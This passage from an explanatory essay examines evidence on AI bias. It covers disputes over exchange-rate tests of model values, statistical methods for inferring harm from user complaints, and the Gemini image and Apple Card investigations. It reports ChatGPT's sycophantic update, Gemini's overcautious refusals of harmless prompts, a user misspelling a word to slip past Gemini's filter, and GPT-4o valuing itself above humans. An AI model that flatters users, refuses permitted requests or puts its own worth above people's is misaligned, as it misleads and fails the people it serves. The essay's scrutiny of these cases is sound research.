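(The published figure in the last row is Arctotherium's reading of a chart in the paper.) The order of the groups stayed the same, and nostalgebraist accepted that the paper had found something real, but the ratios did not hold up. The new wording also names both groups in both options, so a model's positive or negative reaction to a group's name alone has less effect on its choice. That may explain part of the drop.

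Mazeika answered that the prompts deliberately compared states of the world, and that spelling out the deaths describes different states, so the scores should change somewhat. He also said that adding "who would otherwise die" to the original wording had made little difference. He thought this phrase made it clear that only one group could be saved. But nostalgebraist pointed out that the published results did not seem to use the phrase, and the two never resolved the point.

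They also disagreed about noise. The fitted scores sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, which nostalgebraist took as a sign that the scores were unreliable. Mazeika said that small errors between neighbouring amounts were normal and that the overall order was right. Both can be true, but small errors in the scores become larger errors in an exchange rate. In the invented example with *a* = 0.2, an error of 0.2 in one score would multiply or divide the rate by 2.7.

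### Letting the model reason or stay neutral

In the same discussion, Mazeika said that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates "much closer to 1". He compared this to a person's considered judgement as opposed to a snap judgement. He gave no figures, and "closer to 1" could still leave a sizeable preference, though some readers took him to mean that the effect disappears. Answers given without reasoning also matter in practice, because a business that processes thousands of cases may switch reasoning off to save money. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, a gap that vanished with reasoning came back when employers became more selective.

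Another criticism is that the original exchange-rate analysis forced models to choose between A and B. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same eleven countries. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates, so this isn't an exact replication, but the result is hard to reconcile with a strong preference for Japanese over American lives.

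Many other models tend not to take sides when they have the choice. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on stated preferences in general and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of these answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models.

Mazeika defends the forced choice by arguing that it can still detect indifference. According to an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, a model with no preference often picks "A" every time or "B" every time. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this into a 50–50 split, which the scoring treats as indifference. This answers the complaint that the results are just a bias towards one letter, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o ranked countries when forced to choose and treated them as equal when it wasn't.

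The model may have a weak preference that it uses only to break ties. Or developers may have trained it to give a neutral answer to sensitive questions whenever one is available, so the neutral option hides the preference. Khan and colleagues' result is consistent with both explanations. Either way, the preference could matter in a task with no neutral option, such as giving the last hospital bed to one of two patients.

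### Different words for the same people

Arctotherium's own results contain some of the best evidence that models react to wording. "Undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" refer to the same people, but Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration category and more than 40 times as highly as native-born Americans. It ranked "illegal aliens" second from last, below native-born Americans and above only agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The model therefore valued people at least 40 times as highly under the first label as under the second. For GPT-5, the figures imply a ratio of about 11.

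A ratio of 40 between two names for one group is larger than any of the race ratios in the table, so a large exchange rate can arise even when the people are the same. "Illegal aliens" is a hostile term that mostly appears in hostile writing, but models may also have picked up associations with a neutral term like "white". For example, much online text uses "white people" as a group label in arguments about racism, and much less of it discusses white people as patients.

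The same problem affects the paper's claim that GPT-4o is "selfish" because it values its own well-being above that of many humans. In a smaller test on GPT-4o-mini, nostalgebraist found that the model scored years of healthy life highest when the prompt gave them to "you", lower when a description of the model followed "you", and lowest when the prompt used only the description. A model that valued itself consistently should score all three the same.

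A reaction to the word "white" can still cause harm. Medical records and application forms often contain that word, and a patient whom a model ranks lower because of it is worse off whatever the mechanism. But the developer needs to know the mechanism to fix the problem. If the model reacts to the label, it may treat a white patient fairly when the record gives only a name, and a test that uses the label would exaggerate the harm.

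### Changing the task

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their scores depended on how the questions were presented. They translated the questions into other languages, changed the punctuation, renamed the options and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The scores stayed highly correlated across these versions. But none of these changes gave the model a different task in which the answer mattered.

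Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, did this with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model the same choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. The model could reason briefly before choosing. The 50 outcomes included money, nuclear war, animals and human lives in seven regions of the world.

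The overall ranking hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the exchange rates varied considerably. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude it was 3.68 times. This helps explain how Mazeika and nostalgebraist could both be right. A correlation across many outcomes mostly reflects large differences, such as the one between a cure for Alzheimer's disease and $100, so it can stay high while the small differences between groups of people change.

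Task effects of this size probably wouldn't explain all of Arctotherium's results. If Sonnet 4.5's rate of 8 were the highest of five settings and varied as much as a typical rate for Sonnet 4.6, the lowest would still be above 2. But for one pair in twenty, Claude's highest rate was at least 76 times its lowest.

Claude also ranked the outcomes about human lives in almost the same order in every setting, so its ordering of regions is not just noise. The correlation between any two settings was at least 0.96, while the lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3 was 0.42. Trhlik and colleagues did not test race or sex, so it is unknown whether Claude's ordering of racial groups is as stable.

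### What a model says and what it does

Even a stable answer to these questions would still be a stated preference, as Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge. Olli Järviniemi, another critic of the paper, listed several ways to read "willing to trade off roughly 10 lives". It might mean that GPT-4o would recommend sacrificing almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a military conflict, multiply the value of Japanese lives by ten when comparing charities, or accept ten times as many workplace deaths in a company with American employees. He thought the paper provided very little evidence for any of these, and that researchers could test each one by simulating the situation and changing the nationalities.

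Mazeika replied that stated values are still worth studying. Most of us would worry about a person who says he hates people from some country, even if he has never attacked one. The paper also reports answers to open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted score more than 60% of the time. Critics responded that these questions are still hypothetical, so the results show that two ways of asking agree but don't show how a model behaves when doing a task.

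The analogy with the hateful person is also weaker than it looks. A person who says he hates a nationality has usually volunteered it, and other people have some experience of how such statements relate to behaviour. Nobody has comparable experience with a model that is forced to choose between lettered answers. In the hiring tests, Claude models showed racial gaps ranging from zero to 11 percentage points, and we cannot predict from an exchange rate of 8 which of those gaps to expect.

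Tests set in realistic scenarios may give steadier results as well as more relevant ones. When *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reworded its prompts in five ways, answers to a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% (the standard deviation as a share of the average), compared with 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses a suitable design. It presents GPT-5.2 with emergency triage and visa decisions, with one to ten people on each side, and measures how far a hint in the prompt, such as a survey result, pushes the choice either way. This measure can be read as a shift in the exchange rate.

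### The 2026 dashboard and the developers

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the original paper, published its *AI Values Dashboard*, which applies a related method to named people, companies and countries. It covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Some of the changes address the earlier criticism. The models give a brief reason before they choose, and they answer several differently worded questions, such as whom they trust more to do the right thing and whose growing influence they would welcome. The Center publishes separate rankings for each question, along with the models' reasons.

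The dashboard uses Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A gap of 400 points means the model is expected to choose the higher-ranked option ten times as often as the lower one. The dashboard doesn't count lives, so it has no exchange rates. Its scores are easier to defend than a claim that one person is worth ten others, because they only describe how often the model chooses each option. But they neither confirm nor refute Arctotherium's findings on race and sex, because two famous people differ in what they have done as well as in their race, and a model may have good reasons to trust one more.

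Two of its settings could also distort the rankings. The models answer with their reasoning mode switched off and give only the brief reason, and the Center for AI Safety drops refusals from the scores. If a model declined to choose in 90 of 100 comparisons and picked the same person in 8 of the other 10, its score would reflect an 80% preference, even though it usually declined to choose.

Developers seem to have said little publicly about Arctotherium's figures. The closest thing to a response is Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic found that the model's choices between pairs of options changed substantially depending on who asked and how. The test covered a narrow scenario about welfare, so it supports the general criticism of the method but does not show whether any Claude model undervalues white people.

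### Tests that would settle it

People have disputed Arctotherium's audit on much the same grounds as they might dispute a complaint: the prompt was unusual, rewording it changes the result, and the result may have no bearing on real use. These are good objections to the ratios, but they don't show that the models are fair. They also apply to the reassuring results, since Grok 4 Fast's equal treatment was measured with the same forced choices as GPT-5's ratio of 20. A developer that rejects the method because of its own model's bad result therefore can't cite a good result from it.

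A better test would check what the disputed figure predicts. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued one Black life as much as eight white lives, it should save one Black patient and let five white patients die. A developer can ask the model to make that choice, with the deaths spelled out, and can interpret the answer without fitting a curve. The developer can then change one feature of the question at a time.

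| Change to the test | Expected if the model has a stable preference | Expected if it reacts to the word or the format |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "white" with "of German descent", or with typical names | Similar result | Different result |
| Allow the model to choose at random | It still picks by group | It mostly chooses at random |
| Let the model reason first | Similar result | The gap shrinks |
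| Place the choice in a triage or charity task | The gap appears there too | The gap shrinks or vanishes |

The results may well be mixed, because a model can have a weak general preference and also react to particular words. Random choices could also come from training to avoid sensitive answers, so the triage and charity tasks deserve the most weight. These tasks should include versions that mention race only in passing, as a real record would. The developer should run them for every group it can, including those that nobody has complained about. Trhlik and colleagues, most of them at a university, collected 122,500 choices from each model on their 50 outcomes, so a large developer should not leave the question open because of the cost of a test like this.

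## What a set of complaints can show about a model

Arctotherium's complaint came with a test that anyone can rerun, but most complaints about a model describe only one bad answer or one rejected application. A developer that has collected a thousand of them can check whether a group files more complaints than its share of users would suggest. Dai and colleagues worked out when such an excess is evidence that the group suffers more harm. Nobody seems to have tried their method on a chatbot, since public systems for pooling reports about AI are not in mainstream use, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

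### From shares of complaints to rates of harm

A group may file more than its share of complaints because its members suffer more harm, or because they complain more readily about the same harm. The report-to-incidence ratio separates the two. Write *h* for the share of all users who suffer a harmful event, *r* for complaints per user, and *ρ* for the report-to-incidence ratio, *r*/*h*. Let *h*(G), *r*(G) and *ρ*(G) be the same quantities within group G. Then *r*(G) = *ρ*(G) × *h*(G) and *r* = *ρ* × *h*, and dividing one equation by the other gives

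*r*(G)/*r* = [*ρ*(G)/*ρ*] × [*h*(G)/*h*].

The last term is the group's relative risk. The developer can calculate the left side, the group's complaints per person relative to the average, by dividing the group's share of complaints by its share of users. For instance, a group with 20% of users and 35% of complaints files 1.75 times the average number of complaints per person. If this figure is at least *β* and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most *b* times the average, the group's relative risk must be at least *β*/*b*.

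Dai and colleagues give an example in which no group files more than 1.25 times the average number of complaints per harmful event, and one group's share of complaints is at least 1.75 times its share of users. That group's relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, which means its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user.

The hard part is estimating *b*, which nobody can determine from the complaints. The report-to-incidence ratio counts every complaint, whether or not anything went wrong, so *b* has to cover mistaken and dishonest complaints as well as a greater willingness to report real harm. If a group suffered no harm and filed one complaint, its ratio would be infinite and no value of *b* would be large enough.

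The method also requires a known population. *AI for All* (Shams, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) didn't have one. It classified incidents from two public databases of AI failures and found that almost half concerned diversity and inclusion. These databases mostly catalogue news stories about many different systems, so the finding may reflect what journalists like to write about, and it can't show how often any one system treats anyone unfairly.

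### Allowing for false reports

Dai and colleagues have another result that treats false reports separately. Let *t* be the rate at which harmed members of a group complain and *f* the rate at which unharmed members complain, each divided by the average complaint rate among all users. The group's complaints per person, relative to the average, are then *t* × *h*(G) + *f* × (1 − *h*(G)). If this is at least *β*, and harmed people complain more than unharmed people do, rearranging gives

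*h*(G) ≥ (*β* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*).

In one example, *β* is 1.5, unharmed members complain as often as the average user (*f* = 1), and harmed members complain twice as often (*t* = 2). At least half the group must then have been harmed, an extremely high rate for almost any system.

Small changes to the assumptions undo this result. If *f* is 1.25 instead of 1, the minimum falls to a third, and if *f* is 1.5, it falls to zero. So the same complaints could come from a group in which half the members were harmed or from one in which nobody was. False reports are a bigger problem when harm is rare. If one user in 1,000 is harmed and always complains, and one in 1,000 of the others complains by mistake, about half of all complaints are false.

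The paper also contains a slip that could mislead a developer. It states that if every group reports at the same rate and nobody files false reports, the flagged group's rate of harm must exceed some other group's by at least *β* − 1. By the paper's own formula, the difference is at least *β* − 1 times the overall rate of harm. If *β* is 1.5 and harm affects 1% of users, the minimum difference is half a percentage point, not 50 percentage points.

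### A test that updates with each complaint

Complaints arrive over months, and a developer that recalculates the shares every morning will eventually see a large excess by chance. Dai and colleagues deal with this by using a test from the mathematics of gambling, in which an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, each time, that the next complaint will come from the group.

If a group makes up 60% of users, a test can check whether it files more than 60% of complaints. In one possible bet, the gambler's money grows by 20% with each complaint from the group and shrinks by 30% with each complaint from anyone else. If the group files exactly 60% of complaints, the bet is fair, because 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 1. If it files 70%, each complaint multiplies the money by 1.05 on average, and the money tends to grow.

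A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long he plays. A developer can therefore keep a running total of imaginary bets on the complaints, check it after every complaint, and flag the group only if $1 has grown to $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it tests several groups at once, it needs a higher threshold. For 29 groups and at most a 10% chance of any false alarm, the threshold is 29/0.1, or $290.

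In general, each complaint multiplies the money by 1 + *λ*(*x* − *βu*), where *u* is the group's share of users and *x* is 1 if the complaint came from the group and 0 otherwise. The bet above has *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 1, but the test adjusts *λ*, the size of the bet, as it goes. The developer can start with a low *β* and rerun the test with higher values to see how large the excess is. When two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test tends to flag the larger one first, because more complaints come from it.

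The 5% guarantee concerns over-representation among complaints. Dai and colleagues are clear that their tests can't guarantee that the complaints reflect real harm.

### Trials on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues replayed two sets of old data to see how quickly the tests would have found a known problem. The first set came from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US government database that takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health workers. Researchers now know that COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, among young men. Dai and colleagues ran the 2021 myocarditis reports through three versions of the test in the order the reports had arrived, with 29 groups defined by age and sex.

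All three versions flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports depending on the version and on *β*, which ranged from 2 to 3. The alarms would have come between 22 February and 20 April. Boys aged 12 to 17 followed in May or June, after 241 to 612 reports. Regulators had authorised the vaccine for the youngest of them only in May. The speed is impressive, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In 2021 somebody would first have had to pick myocarditis out of all the symptoms in the database, perhaps because doctors had described individual cases.

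The mortgage trial is closer to a complaint about bias. It used 2019 records from three large American lenders and 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite low debts relative to income. No complaints existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated them under three assumptions about which rejected applicants would complain. The table shows the betting version, averaged over 100 runs.

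| Who complains most | Complaints before first alarm, *β* = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Complaints before first alarm, *β* = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

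The flagged groups did receive more of these refusals, even when most complaints came from people with weak applications. But the test flagged groups sooner when the complaints were poorer, so a quick flag does not indicate a serious problem. One faster version of the test performed badly in one setting, where the flagged groups had an average relative risk of only 1.05, although that figure is very different from neighbouring ones and may be a misprint.

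The good results were also partly due to luck. When applicants in poor financial health complained most, one group filed 2.7 times the average number of complaints per harmful event. With *β* at 1.8, the guaranteed minimum was 1.8/2.7, or 0.67, which is no evidence of extra harm. The test still found a harmed group, probably because the groups with the most refusals overall also had the most refusals of financially healthy applicants, an overlap that a developer can't count on.

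Relative risk also measures disparity, not differential treatment, since a lender may have had other reasons to refuse some of these applicants. Even with perfect complaint data, a developer would know only where to run a paired test and would still need to run it.

### A thousand invented complaints

In a hypothetical example, white people make up 60% of a chatbot's users and file 700 of 1,000 complaints of unfair treatment. Their share of complaints is 1.17 times their share of users, and they complain (700/60)/(300/40), or 1.56, times as often per user as everyone else. The difference in harm this implies depends on how many complaints each group files per harmful event.

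| White users' complaints per harmful event, relative to others' | Implied harm per white user, relative to others' |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 1.56 |
| 1.25 | 1.24 |
| 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.62 |

If white users report harmful events at the same rate as others, the model harms them 56% more often. If they file 1.5 times as many reports per harmful event, the difference almost disappears, and if they file twice as many, the model harms other users more. Chance matters much less, since with 1,000 complaints, random variation could move the 1.56 to roughly 1.4 or 1.8. Ten thousand complaints would narrow that range considerably but wouldn't show which of the table's reporting rates is correct.

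The example also shows a problem with comparing each group with the average. If a group makes up 60% of users, its share of complaints can be at most 1/0.6, or 1.67, times its share of users, even if it files every complaint. For a group with 5% of users, the limit is 20 times. Setting *β* at 1.5 for every group therefore makes the threshold harder for larger groups to reach. White users would have to file 90% of complaints to reach it, which means complaining six times as often per person as other users, whereas the group with 5% of users would have to complain only 1.54 times as often. Comparing each group with everyone outside it, as the table does, removes this problem.

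### Whether surveys can supply the missing number

The developer can't use Pew's survey to tell which row applies, because it doesn't measure how readily white users complain. Pew asked about American society, and the answers don't show who would report a chatbot, or how many people would do so after a fair answer. Someone may believe strongly that white people face discrimination and never file a complaint, and the few people who do file one may be unlike the rest.

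Beliefs can affect reporting, as VAERS data show. *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States* (Asch, Luo and Chen, 2024) compared 620,456 reports with how each state voted in 2020. For each additional 10 percentage points of the vote that went to the Republican candidate, the odds that a vaccinated person generated a report were 5% higher, and the odds of a report of a severe event were 25% higher. This implies that a state that voted 65% Republican would have about 16% more reports per vaccinated person than one that voted 35% Republican, and nearly twice as many reports of severe events.

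The comparison is between states, so it can't show who filed the reports. It also can't show whether Republicans reported too much or Democrats too little. Still, VAERS staff don't verify a report when it comes in, and it is hard to think of a medical reason for a vaccine to harm people more in Republican states.

Political bias in reporting doesn't discredit the myocarditis finding, because young men and older women live in the same states, and later medical studies confirmed it. But such bias makes comparisons unreliable between groups that differ in politics, as White and Black Americans do, so it could well matter for complaints about race.

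Asch and colleagues found no such link between voting and reported side effects for flu vaccines. The effect appeared only for the vaccine people were arguing about, so a general political outlook was evidently not enough to change how people reported side effects. By analogy, white users' beliefs about employers and universities may affect their complaints less than what they have heard about the particular model. Surveys of group-level belief are therefore a reason to try a range of values for *b* and show the result for each, but not to pick 1.5 over 1 or 2.

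### Measuring how often people report

Researchers in other fields have measured reporting rates instead of assuming them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports of the same incident, such as a fallen tree in New York. They proved that simple counts of reported incidents can never show whether a neighbourhood with few reports has few fallen trees or few people who report them. But suppose one neighbourhood reports ten trees once each and another reports five trees twice each. Both have sent in ten reports, but the repeat reports suggest that people in the second neighbourhood rarely leave a fallen tree unreported.

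The first report of an incident shows that the problem exists. To estimate how fast residents report problems, Liu and colleagues counted further reports of each incident until an inspection or a cut-off date, leaving out repeat calls by the same person. They then divided the total number of these reports by the total waiting time. Using more than 100,000 reports from New York and 900,000 from Chicago, they found that residents of some neighbourhoods reported the same kind of problem three times as fast as residents of others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population.

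Most conversations with a chatbot are private, so usually no one else can report the same bad answer. Duplicate complaints would be useful mainly for faults that many users run into separately, such as a prompt that always produces the same offensive reply. Even then, the users would have to find the fault themselves rather than read about it online.

Comparing complaints with a list of known victims shows more directly who complains. Devesh Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, obtained customer records from nine companies that the authorities had pursued for fraud or similar offences. The cases ranged from about 1,800 victims to more than 12 million. He matched the victims' postcodes to those of people who had complained. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018) estimates that areas with only Black residents produce 61%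 fewer complaints per victim than areas with no Black residents, holding income, education and other traits constant. The equivalent gap for Hispanic residents is 43%.

A fall of 61% means that victims in the areas with no Black residents filed about 2.6 times as many complaints, which is further than the invented table goes. Correcting for it changes the picture completely. Raw complaint rates across all types of fraud were only slightly higher in heavily Black areas than in areas with few Black residents. Once Raval had given more weight to complaints from places where victims seldom complain, the implied rate of victimisation in heavily Black areas was more than three times as high. (Why some victims stay silent is a separate question.)

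These figures are also evidence against estimating *b* from surveys. Black adults are more likely than white adults to believe that their own group faces discrimination, so a developer would expect them to complain more per harmful event. But Raval found that people in heavily Black areas complain less, although he studied fraud rather than discrimination and compared areas rather than individuals.

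A developer can't just apply Raval's figure of 2.6, because who complains depends on where they can complain. In a study of millions of complaints to several organisations, he found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received complaints at much higher rates from Black and college-educated areas than the FTC or the Better Business Bureaus did. Complaint rates also depend on the type of problem. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* reports that, in a survey of victims, about 20% of people cheated by debt-relief schemes had complained to the government or a Better Business Bureau, compared with fewer than 1% of people who bought fraudulent weight-loss products.

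The developer needs a reporting rate for its own model, complaint form and the type of unfairness at issue. It could run paired tests on a random sample of ordinary conversations and count how often the answer gets worse for each group. Dividing each group's complaints by this estimate of harm gives its report-to-incidence ratio. The developer would then have measured the harm and would no longer need the complaints to infer it, but the ratio would help it interpret later complaints.

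### Comparisons in which the reporting rate cancels

A developer can make some comparisons without knowing what share of harms users report. Suppose white users filed 60% of complaints for a year, in line with their share of users, and 70% in the month after an update. If their readiness to report harm hasn't changed relative to other users', their relative rate of harm is now 1.56 times what it was. That gives the developer a strong reason to compare the old and new versions of the model.

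Public posts can reveal changes in how people use a model. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) tracks posts in a large online forum about ChatGPT. Posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support rose substantially after OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024, and OpenAI could have noticed the rise almost as it happened. The posts can't show how common such use was among all users, because only some people post.

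The assumption fails if something else changes people's willingness to complain in the same month. A post like Musk's could do this without any change to the model. To check, the developer could look at who files other kinds of complaint, much as Asch and colleagues used reports about flu vaccines. If white users' share of complaints about crashes and billing rose too, they have probably become more willing to complain in general. If only complaints about race rose, the developer still has to find out whether the model or the publicity caused the increase.

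### Campaigns and copied complaints

One person can distort a very large set of complaints. In the 2022 fiscal year, the civil rights office of the US Education Department received 18,804 complaints, the most in its history, and 9,498 of them alleged sex discrimination. One person filed 7,339 of the sex discrimination complaints, K-12 Dive reported. Without that person, the total would have been 11,465, and sex discrimination's share would have dropped from about half to 19%.

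In fiscal year 2023, one person filed 5,590 complaints with the U.S. Department of Education's Office for Civil Rights, according to CSBA's *OCR handled a record number of complaints in FY 2023*. The department's *Protecting Civil Rights*, a review of the office's work from 2021 to 2025, highlights three record years in a row for complaints. Without bulk filings like this one, neither 2022 nor 2023 would have exceeded the 16,720 complaints the office received in 2016.

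All of those complaints may have been valid, since one person can find violations at thousands of schools. But the totals are a poor guide to how many people believed that a school had wronged them. A developer can solve this problem by counting people instead of complaints, if it can recognise the same person under different accounts.

A campaign by many people is harder to correct for. If 750 users complain and 60% of them are white, complaints from another 250 white users produce the invented example's 700 white complainants out of 1,000. On a service with ten million users, those 250 people are one user in 40,000. It takes far more people to distort a system that collects ratings. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated X's system, in which users rate notes that add context to posts. Once about 20% of raters coordinated against notes with a particular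 slant, the algorithm suppressed every such note that it should have published.

According to *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), false reports are already common in online communities, where people file them to overwhelm moderators or to frame other users. People with real problems can also distort the data by exaggerating them after learning that urgent cases get priority, as *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) explains. A developer that sorts complaints by how serious they sound would encourage this exaggeration.

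A sudden surge in complaints can come from a real fault in the model rather than a campaign. In April 2025 many people complained on social media that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, agree with conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. They were right, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. A bad update and a call to action can produce surges that look identical in the counts, and testing the model is the only reliable way to tell them apart.

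Copied complaints can mislead the gambling test even when everyone is sincere, because the test assumes that each complaint is independent of the last. Suppose a screenshot of one answer goes viral, and 17 white users report it in a row soon after the test begins. With the bet described above, the gambler's money grows to 1.2 to the 17th power, or about $22, and the test flags white users because of that one answer. Dai and colleagues note that a different statistical model could replace the assumption of independence, but the developer would need to know how complaints spread from person to person. A cruder remedy is to group complaints that cite the same prompt and count each group once, but this loses information if the users found the fault separately.

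### Who complained, and for whom

All these calculations require knowing each person's group, which developers often don't. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 people in the invented example state their race, and 420 of those are white. That is again 70%, but the race of the other 400 is unknown. If none of them is white, the white share is 42%, and if all of them are, it is 82%. White users would then complain anywhere from half as often to three times as often per person as other users. Neither extreme is likely, but people who distrust the company may be less willing to state their race, and distrust may be more common in some groups than in others, so the true share may still differ from 70%.

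Government data has the same gaps. VAERS reports didn't include race, so Dai and colleagues could not test for racial differences in side effects. They also had no count of vaccinations by age and sex together, so they estimated it by multiplying the separate shares for age and sex. Raval had to infer race from postcodes. A chatbot company may know less than these researchers did, and has to estimate the make-up of both its users and the people who complain.

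The person who complains may not be the person affected. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (2015) describes bystanders who reported harassment without the victim's knowledge. If ten bystanders report one harmful event, the report-to-incidence ratio is 10, and a developer that records the bystanders' race can attribute the harm to the wrong group. Musk's complaint on behalf of Asians described no event, so it should not be counted in a table of harms, but it may still be a reason to test the model.

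A complaint form should ask separately who is complaining and who was affected. In hiring, the affected people are applicants, who may never have used the model or known that the employer used it. The developer has to compare complaints with each group's share of applicants, not of users, and usually only the employer has those figures.

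## Bias complaints that were later investigated

In four well-known cases, a company, a regulator or outside researchers investigated complaints of bias. Only one of the four products was built around a chatbot, but all four raise much the same problems of evidence. The cases illustrate different kinds of outcome, so they can't be used to estimate how often complaints are right.

### Gemini's pictures of people

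In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. Within three weeks, many users were complaining that Gemini wouldn't depict white people. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* reports that one user asked for a German soldier of 1943, misspelling "soldier" to get past a filter, and got what looked like Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniforms. It also describes users asking for a glamour shot of a couple from a named group. Gemini produced pictures for "Chinese", "Jewish" and "South African", but refused for "white" because of the risk of "perpetuating harmful stereotypes".

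The prompts about couples are better evidence than most complaints contain, because they come close to a paired test in which only the name of the group changes, and anyone could try them. A single refusal might still have happened by chance. According to the account on downes.ca, reporters at The Verge got mixed results when they tried similar prompts. Gemini drew Vikings for one reporter but not for another, and it refused to show Nazi-era German soldiers or "an American president from the 1800s".

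Google knew how it had built Gemini, so it could look for causes in the design as well as rerun prompts. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people for requests such as "football players", but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and treated harmless prompts as sensitive. The first cause explains the soldiers and the second explains the refused couple. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get one. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a note that some responses had "shown bias" and that this was "completely unacceptable".

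The users were right, but Google didn't explain why the excess caution applied to "white" and not to "Chinese". Raghavan also gave no figures, so an outsider can't tell from his account how often Gemini refused requests for white people or measure how much a later version improved.

Complaints about prompts that name no group are harder to judge. The Verge's article pointed out that white faces are historically accurate for a German soldier in 1943, but "an American woman" could be of any race. If about 60% of American women are white, a batch of four portraits drawn at random would include no white woman about one time in 40. If thousands of people tried the prompt, some would get such a batch even from a fair generator and might post it. To tell a fault from chance, an auditor would have to run the prompt many times and decide what mix of people would be correct.

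Google turned off the generation of pictures of people while it worked on a fix. Pichai promised better tests and changes to how the company launches products. When Google began to restore the feature with a newer image model, it said in *New in Gemini* that it had improved its evaluation sets and its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). A tester who had run the couple prompt with a dozen ethnic labels before the launch would probably have found the original fault in an afternoon.

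### Apple Card's credit limits

The complaint about the Apple Card was just as specific but turned out very differently. Apple launched the credit card in August 2019, and the bank Goldman Sachs decided who got one and set the credit limits. On 7 November, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that his limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state, where the law generally treats what either spouse acquires during marriage as belonging to both. A co-founder of Apple replied that he had also received much better terms than his wife.

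Within days Goldman Sachs raised both women's limits to match their husbands'. The increases were not necessarily an admission of bias, because a bank has an obvious reason to placate two prominent customers whether or not they are right.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated the complaints and published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and analysed Goldman Sachs's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. They used regression, a statistical method, to estimate whether women did worse than men with similar finances. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the Department found no unlawful discrimination. It also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had sent the Department a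 discrimination complaint, and in every case the bank identified lawful factors such as credit score, debt or missed payments.

Lenders assess each person's own credit history, even when a married couple shares their money. The complaint was probably so persuasive because a husband and wife who share their money look like a natural paired test. The couples who complained had compared their credit limits but not their credit files, and the spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card.

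The Department's report gives no estimate of the difference between men and women, so a reader can't tell how small a difference the regression would have detected. The data covered applicants in New York, which isn't a community property state. The couple whose complaint started the investigation lived in one, so the data presumably left them out.

The choice of what to hold constant matters more, because a regression that compares women with men who have the same credit history can't detect a disadvantage already in that history. The Department acknowledged that credit scores often reflect past racial and gender discrimination, and that women in general still qualify for less credit than white men. A wife whose name isn't on the mortgage may therefore get a lower limit from a bank that applies the same rule to everyone. Similarly, comparing only the licence holders at the invented company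 with the licence rule would show how the company treats them, but not whether it should require the licence. The Department also looked for neutral policies with unequal effects and found no violation, but it didn't publish the unadjusted gap between men's and women's limits.

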